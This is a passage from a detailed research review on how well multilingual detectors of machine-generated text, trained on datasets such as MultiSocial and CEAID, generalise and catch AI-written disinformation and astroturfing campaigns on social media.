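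Gemini's posts were also absent from training, but the fine-tuned detectors do only slightly worse on them than on the other generators' posts. This suggests a new generator alone needn't hurt performance much, although Gemini's long posts may be easy to detect.

### Training on a broader mix

One way to keep a detector from learning the peculiarities of its training data is to make that data more varied. In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) combined MultiSocial with news articles, then added human texts in further languages and about 120,000 machine texts altered to make them harder to detect. The resulting dataset had nearly a million texts in 44 languages, with machine texts from 16 generators. For comparison, they trained an mDeBERTa baseline on only the original MultiSocial and news training sets.

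They then tested the detectors on two outside collections. MIX contains 200,000 texts from existing datasets, covering 75 generators and seven languages. The other comes from the 2024 SemEval detection contest. The last two columns give the share of machine-generated texts that each detector caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Detector | AUC, MultiSocial | AUC, MIX | AUC, SemEval | Caught, MultiSocial | Caught, MIX |
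|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, baseline | 0.975 | 0.550 | 0.831 | 89% | 0% |
| mDeBERTa, broader training | 0.954 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 78% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9b, broader training | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.945 | 84% | 52% |

The baseline is the best of the three on MultiSocial but close to guessing on MIX. It detects no machine-generated texts on MIX because no threshold brings its false positive rate down to 5%. More than 5% of the human texts must share its highest score, so even the strictest threshold flags too many.

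Compared with the baseline, Gemma's AUC is 0.02 lower on MultiSocial and 0.34 higher on MIX. At a 5% false positive rate, it detects five fewer of every 100 machine-generated posts on MultiSocial but 52 more of every 100 machine-generated texts on MIX. For a detector meant for real use, the gain on MIX far outweighs the loss on MultiSocial.

It is less certain how much of Gemma's gain comes from the broader training, since Gemma is also a far larger model. When Macko and colleagues gave the baseline's own model the broader training, its AUC on MIX rose by only 0.12, about a third of Gemma's gain. They didn't train Gemma the old way, so the rest could come from its size, from larger models making better use of varied data, or from both. They also didn't test the parts of the broader training separately, so we don't know how much the altered texts contributed.

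The MIX scores may also slightly overstate how well the new detectors perform. During training, the team repeatedly tested each model on a sample of 2,000 MIX texts, only 1% of the collection, and used the results to decide which version to keep.

Even the best detector remains hard to use on unfamiliar texts. With its threshold at 0.5, Gemma wrongly flags 5% of human posts in MultiSocial but 22% of human texts in MIX. Someone who set the threshold on familiar posts would get about four times as many false alarms as expected, and might not find out without labelled human texts from the new source. Macko's contest-winning detector has a similar weakness. Its AUC was above 0.99 on the contest's validation texts, which were part of the detector's training data, but 0.70 on the MIX sample (Macko, 2025, *mdok of KInIT*).

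### What CEAID adds

Macko and Kopál's CEAID examines which languages to train on. It combines MultiSocial posts with news articles in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, 188,098 texts in all. Macko and Kopál left Slovak and Slovenian out of training to serve as unseen languages. They trained four models on each of the 31 possible combinations of the other five, from a single language to all five, always with the same number of texts.

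Mean AUC across all seven test languages ranges only from 0.933, when the detector is trained on Croatian alone, to 0.967, when it is trained on all five languages. All the versions trained on one language rank in the bottom ten, and most of the best combinations include German and Polish. About two-thirds of the differences aren't statistically significant, so by this measure the exact choice of training languages hardly matters as long as there are at least two.

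The choice of training languages can matter a lot at a 5% false positive rate. Detectors trained on all five languages catch 85% of machine texts on average, and those trained on Czech and Croatian catch 17%, though their AUCs differ by only 0.02. The spread of the results implies that three of the four Czech-Croatian detectors caught almost no machine texts, as happened with the baseline on MIX.

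Slovenian is the hardest language for detectors to transfer to, and training on Croatian, its closest relative among the training languages, works worst. Detectors trained only on Croatian have an AUC of 0.86 on Slovenian, compared with 0.93 for those trained only on German. Adding Croatian to other training languages also seems to hurt. Across the 16 combinations that include Croatian, detectors catch an average of 21% of Slovenian machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 62% across the 15 that don't. Macko and Kopál call the poor transfer surprising and don't explain it. It suggests that training languages shouldn't be chosen by language family alone, although Russian did help with Ukrainian.

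CEAID trained every detector on an equal mixture of news and posts, so it doesn't test whether a detector trained only on news works on posts. It does show that one detector can handle both when trained on both. The best Llama-3.2-3B versions score 0.995 on news and 0.951 on posts. The best training languages also depend on the kind of text. For mDeBERTa, training on Czech alone works best for news, and training on German alone works best for posts. Czech and German came out ahead in a comparison of many versions on the same test set, so chance probably played a part.

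KInIT's *Výskumná správa o optimalizovanej architektúre systému na detekciu strojovo-generovaného textu* (2026), a Slovak-language report on the design of detection systems, uses CEAID to compare one detector for several languages with a separate detector for each. The differences in AUC are at most about 0.01. Averaging the scores of five single-language detectors works best on posts for three of the four base models, but it means running five models on every text. KInIT recommends running only the detector that matches the text's language, partly because developers can then add a language without retraining the existing detectors. The system must first identify the language correctly for this to work.

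## Would these detectors catch a coordinated disinformation campaign?

A detector trained on MultiSocial would probably miss many individual posts in a campaign, especially if the operators had adapted their language model to the way people write on social media. Detectors do much better when they combine many posts from one account, at least on bots from 2023 that were easy to find. But a flag only suggests that a model wrote the text, and doesn't show that the text is false or that anyone coordinated it.

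### Campaigns don't paraphrase random posts

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, object to MultiSocial's use of three rounds of paraphrasing to generate posts. They are concerned with astroturfing, in which an organiser fakes widespread support for a cause or opposition to it. An astroturfer wants to promote a particular position and has little reason to reword strangers' posts. Three rounds of paraphrasing would also triple the cost of each post.

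They agree, though, that pairing human and machine posts keeps detectors from relying on the subject, so they kept the pairs. But they had models write new tweets from a short description of each human tweet's topic and stance. For comparison, they also had models paraphrase human tweets, as MultiSocial does. The result was 505,159 English posts on 11 divisive topics, including Brexit, abortion and COVID-19.

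The table gives accuracy on an equal mix of human and GPT-4o posts, so guessing would score 50%. The trained detector is a RoBERTa model that learned from posts produced in the same way as the test posts. GPTZero is a commercial detector that Dawkins and colleagues used without modification.

| How GPT-4o produced the posts | Trained detector | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase of a human tweet | 90.0% | 68.7% |
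| Three successive paraphrases | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| Variations on a human tweet | 86.7% | 62.3% |
| New tweet from a topic and stance | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| The same, by a version of GPT-4o adapted to tweets | 71.6% | 49.4% |

Text paraphrased three times is easier to detect than text paraphrased once, and the same was true of the three other models in the study. MultiSocial's extra rounds of paraphrasing moved the posts away from their human originals but probably also made them easier for trained detectors to identify.

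The table doesn't entirely support the objection, however. When GPT-4o hadn't been adapted, the tweets it wrote from a topic and stance, the more realistic method, were the easiest of all to detect. Paraphrased posts may therefore be harder to detect than those from a campaign that simply prompts an ordinary model. MultiSocial's bigger gap is its lack of posts from adapted models.

Even 71.6% is optimistic, because the detector was trained on the adapted model's own output, which a campaign would not share. Detectors trained on tweets by unadapted models scored only 50 to 56% on tweets by adapted ones. People did little better. The 250 people whom Dawkins and colleagues asked to judge tweets were right 61.2% of the time when the generated tweets came from the ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the adapted one.

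Macko has since tested detectors on posts that do push a stance. In *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, 16 models wrote 17,280 texts for or against six disinformation narratives, tailored to particular audiences and platforms. Three detectors caught 77% of the texts on average. Other language models graded how well each text suited its platform. Excluding refusals and garbled texts, the detectors caught 93% of the lowest-graded texts but 67% of the highest-graded ones.

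The detectors caught 75% of the texts meant for X, the lowest rate for any platform, though the rates for Telegram and Mastodon were only two or three points higher. Detection rates varied far more by generator. The detectors caught 96% of the texts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, but only 56% of those by Gemma-3-27B and 37% of that model's English texts. They caught slightly more of the texts supporting disinformation (78%) than of those opposing it (75%).

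These figures may overstate the detectors' performance. The English texts averaged 198 words and those in other languages were longer, whereas a human post in MultiSocial averages 13 words. The study also had no comparable human texts, so it couldn't measure how many human-written posts the detectors would wrongly flag at the same thresholds.

### Judging accounts instead of posts

A campaign usually needs many posts, which gives a detector more text to analyze. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a detector on MultiSocial and tested it on their own dataset of imitated Reddit and Telegram users. Its AUC fell from 0.974 on MultiSocial to 0.700 on the new dataset. It scored 0.812 on imitations by an 8-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.596 on those by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also did worse when the generator was given some of the user's earlier conversations.

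They then turned to Fox8-23, a collection of tweets by real bots and by people. Its bots come from a network that Yang and Menczer (2023) identified in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* through tweets that revealed the use of AI, such as refusals containing the words "as an AI language model". The bots' recent tweets included 1,205 such self-revealing tweets. About 81% of these resulted from requests for harmful or hateful content that broke OpenAI's rules, though such requests are also the most likely to produce a telltale refusal.

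The table gives AUCs. For the last column, Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each account's tweets and ranked the accounts by those averages.

| Detector | Imitations of real users, per post | Fox8-23, per post | Fox8-23, per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on MultiSocial | 0.700 | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Binoculars | 0.665 | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| OSM-Det, an existing detector trained on English texts | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
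| mBERT trained on imitated users | 0.961 | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa trained on imitated users | 0.969 | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 1B trained on imitated users | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.941 |

In the two XLM-RoBERTa rows, training on posts that imitate users instead of on MultiSocial raises the AUC on real bots from 0.582 to 0.714 per post and from 0.744 to 0.972 per account. It also helps that the imitations are replies in a conversation, like many of the bots' tweets.

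Averaging works because chance errors on individual posts tend to cancel out. Suppose a detector gives human posts an average score of 0.4 and machine posts 0.5, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The two groups overlap heavily, and the AUC is only 0.64. If scores are averaged over 25 independent posts per account, the group averages stay the same, but the standard deviation of the account scores is a fifth as large, at 0.04, and the AUC rises to 0.96.

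Real posts from one account aren't independent, so averaging over them usually helps less than it would if they were. If a detector misclassifies a person's normal style as machine-generated, averaging more of that person's posts only makes the error more consistent. This may be why the detector trained on MultiSocial reaches just 0.744 per account. The best detector, mBERT, reached an AUC of about 0.97 with only 20 tweets per account.

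By the same reasoning, averaging scores across a network of accounts might also help. An operator could keep each account below 20 posts by spreading a campaign over hundreds of accounts. But an investigator who already suspected those accounts, perhaps because they share links at the same moment, could average their scores together. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged scores only within accounts, so how well this works is unknown.

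It is also unclear how well the scores on Fox8-23 carry over to current bots. The tweets date from 2023, and Yang and Menczer could find the bots only because their operators failed to filter out the language model's refusals. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that a detector that does well on these tweets may struggle with more advanced bots. Fox8-23 contains nothing comparable to the operations that The Jerusalem Post described in September 2026, citing a New York Times investigation, in which groups in China, Iran and Israel used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots.

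### How much disinformation is machine-generated?

In *Beyond Speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used two detectors, one trained partly on MultiSocial, to look for machine-generated text among real posts that fact-checkers had examined. The detectors flagged 0.93% of posts from 2021, 1.85% from 2023 and 2.15% from early 2024, so the share roughly doubled after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The share also differed by language and platform.

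The paper reports a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 93% or more, but that figure comes from test datasets in which about half or more of the texts are machine-generated. Precision depends heavily on this balance. On MultiSocial, the detectors had a true positive rate of 49.88% and a false positive rate of 1.08%, so 98% of their flags would be correct if there were equal numbers of human and machine posts. If only a few posts in a hundred were machine-generated, human posts would far outnumber machine posts, and a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

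It is possible to correct for this. The flagged posts consist of the machine posts that the detectors catch and the human posts that they wrongly flag:

flagged share = true share × true positive rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For 2023, this is (1.85 − 1.08) / (49.88 − 1.08), or about 1.6%. Of every 10,000 posts, about 158 would be machine-generated, and the detectors would catch 79 of them. They would also flag 106 of the 9,842 human posts, so only 79 of the 185 flags, or 43%, would be correct.

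The last two columns below are a recalculation from the published rates, not results from the paper.

| Period | Flagged | Estimated true share | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.93% | None (the formula gives a negative number) | None |
| 2023 | 1.85% | 1.6% | 43% |
| Early 2024 | 2.15% | 2.2% | 51% |

The estimates depend on the detectors' error rates, which nobody has measured on fact-checked posts. On data from the SemEval detection contest, the false positive rate was 5.79%. That is higher than the share of posts flagged in any of these periods, so using it gives no positive estimate for any of them. It can't be the right rate for these posts, since the detectors flagged far fewer than 5.79% of them altogether, but it shows how much the rate varies from one kind of text to another.

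The true positive rate is just as uncertain. If the detectors caught only 25% of the machine-generated posts, half the rate on MultiSocial, the estimate for 2023 would double to 3.2%. A rate that low is quite possible, given how poorly detectors do on posts from adapted models.

The evidence that the share of flagged posts rose is stronger than the evidence for how many posts were machine-generated. Language models were little used in 2021, so nearly all of that year's flags were probably false, which would make 0.93% a fair estimate of the false positive rate on this kind of post. If that rate stayed the same, false alarms can't explain why the flagged share doubled. But the rate could have changed if the later posts came from a different mix of languages and platforms. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, because the detectors may simply make more mistakes in the languages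 with more flags.

### Machine-generated doesn't mean false or coordinated

A campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 shows that a text detector might catch only a small part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), operators very likely based in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts and comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Most of these posts and comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia.

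OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A perfect detector of machine-generated text would have flagged the promotional posts but passed any copied article that a person had written. OpenAI could connect the posts to their operators because it could see the ChatGPT accounts behind them. It wouldn't have had that information if the operators had run an open model on their own computers.

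The opposite mistake is to treat every machine-generated post as suspect. Dawkins and colleagues point out that language models help people write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of people more than others. Astroturfing also doesn't require false claims, since it fakes the number of people who hold an opinion.

KInIT's RobIndAI project treats machine-generated text as a "positive indicator" of mass-spread disinformation. This is reasonable if campaigns use language models more than ordinary users do. But the indicator weakens as more people use these models for everyday writing, and *Beyond Speculation* can't show how strong it is without a comparable sample of ordinary posts.

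### Are the fears justified?

Macko thinks so. *Beyond Speculation* presents its findings as evidence that fears of misuse are justified and calls for machine-generated text to carry a label. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that such fears are overblown, for three main reasons:

- Misinformation is already plentiful and free, yet most people consume little of it. What limits its spread is demand and attention, so a larger supply should change little.
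- Better-written misinformation would still reach few people, because most get their news from mainstream outlets. Its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance.
- Personalised messages still have to reach their targets, and the evidence that targeting makes political messages more persuasive is weak.

They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies. Two years later, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections hadn't occurred.

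Reports of actual campaigns give this view some support. The Russian operation's posts typically drew few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the posting accounts seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

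*Beyond Speculation* measures how much machine-generated text there is among fact-checked posts, not how many people saw it or changed their minds, so its figure of around 2% is compatible with both the sceptics' view and the opposing one. The paper may also miss the campaigns that matter most here, since fact-checkers have little reason to pick out a fake supporter who says nothing false.

The argument about demand is also weaker when applied to astroturfing. People can be influenced by what seems to be a crowd without looking for misinformation, and language models make it easy to fake one. Someone still has to see the posts, and DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether they then change public opinion remains an open question.

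### Using the detectors

Macko and his co-authors don't want platforms to act on a detector's output automatically. The ethics statement in *MultiSocial* restricts the released materials to research, because a false positive could harm the person who wrote the post. They also recommend testing a detector on any new platform or language before using it. Trokhymovych and colleagues likewise say their models shouldn't be used to ban accounts without human review.

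This caution is hard to reconcile with the call for labels if platforms rely on detectors to apply them. At the 1.08% false positive rate, a platform would wrongly label 10,800 of every million human posts. Labels from the companies running the generators would avoid these errors, but a campaign using its own copy of an open model could leave them out.

Fact-checkers already use a detector from Macko's earlier work. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, partly backed by the EU through the vera.ai project, that is part of a browser plugin with more than 140,000 users. When a journalist enters the address of an article or post, the tool checks the content against known fakes and looks for signs such as persuasion techniques and machine-generated text.

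The tool's detectors come from the 2023 news benchmark, not MultiSocial, and were trained on English, Spanish and Russian articles. The tool displays an overall percentage and labels each sentence on a four-class scale from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated". Journalists should be especially careful with the sentence labels, because a single sentence gives a detector as little evidence as a short post. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who rated the tool 3.56 out of 5 overall, but the rating measures satisfaction, not accuracy.
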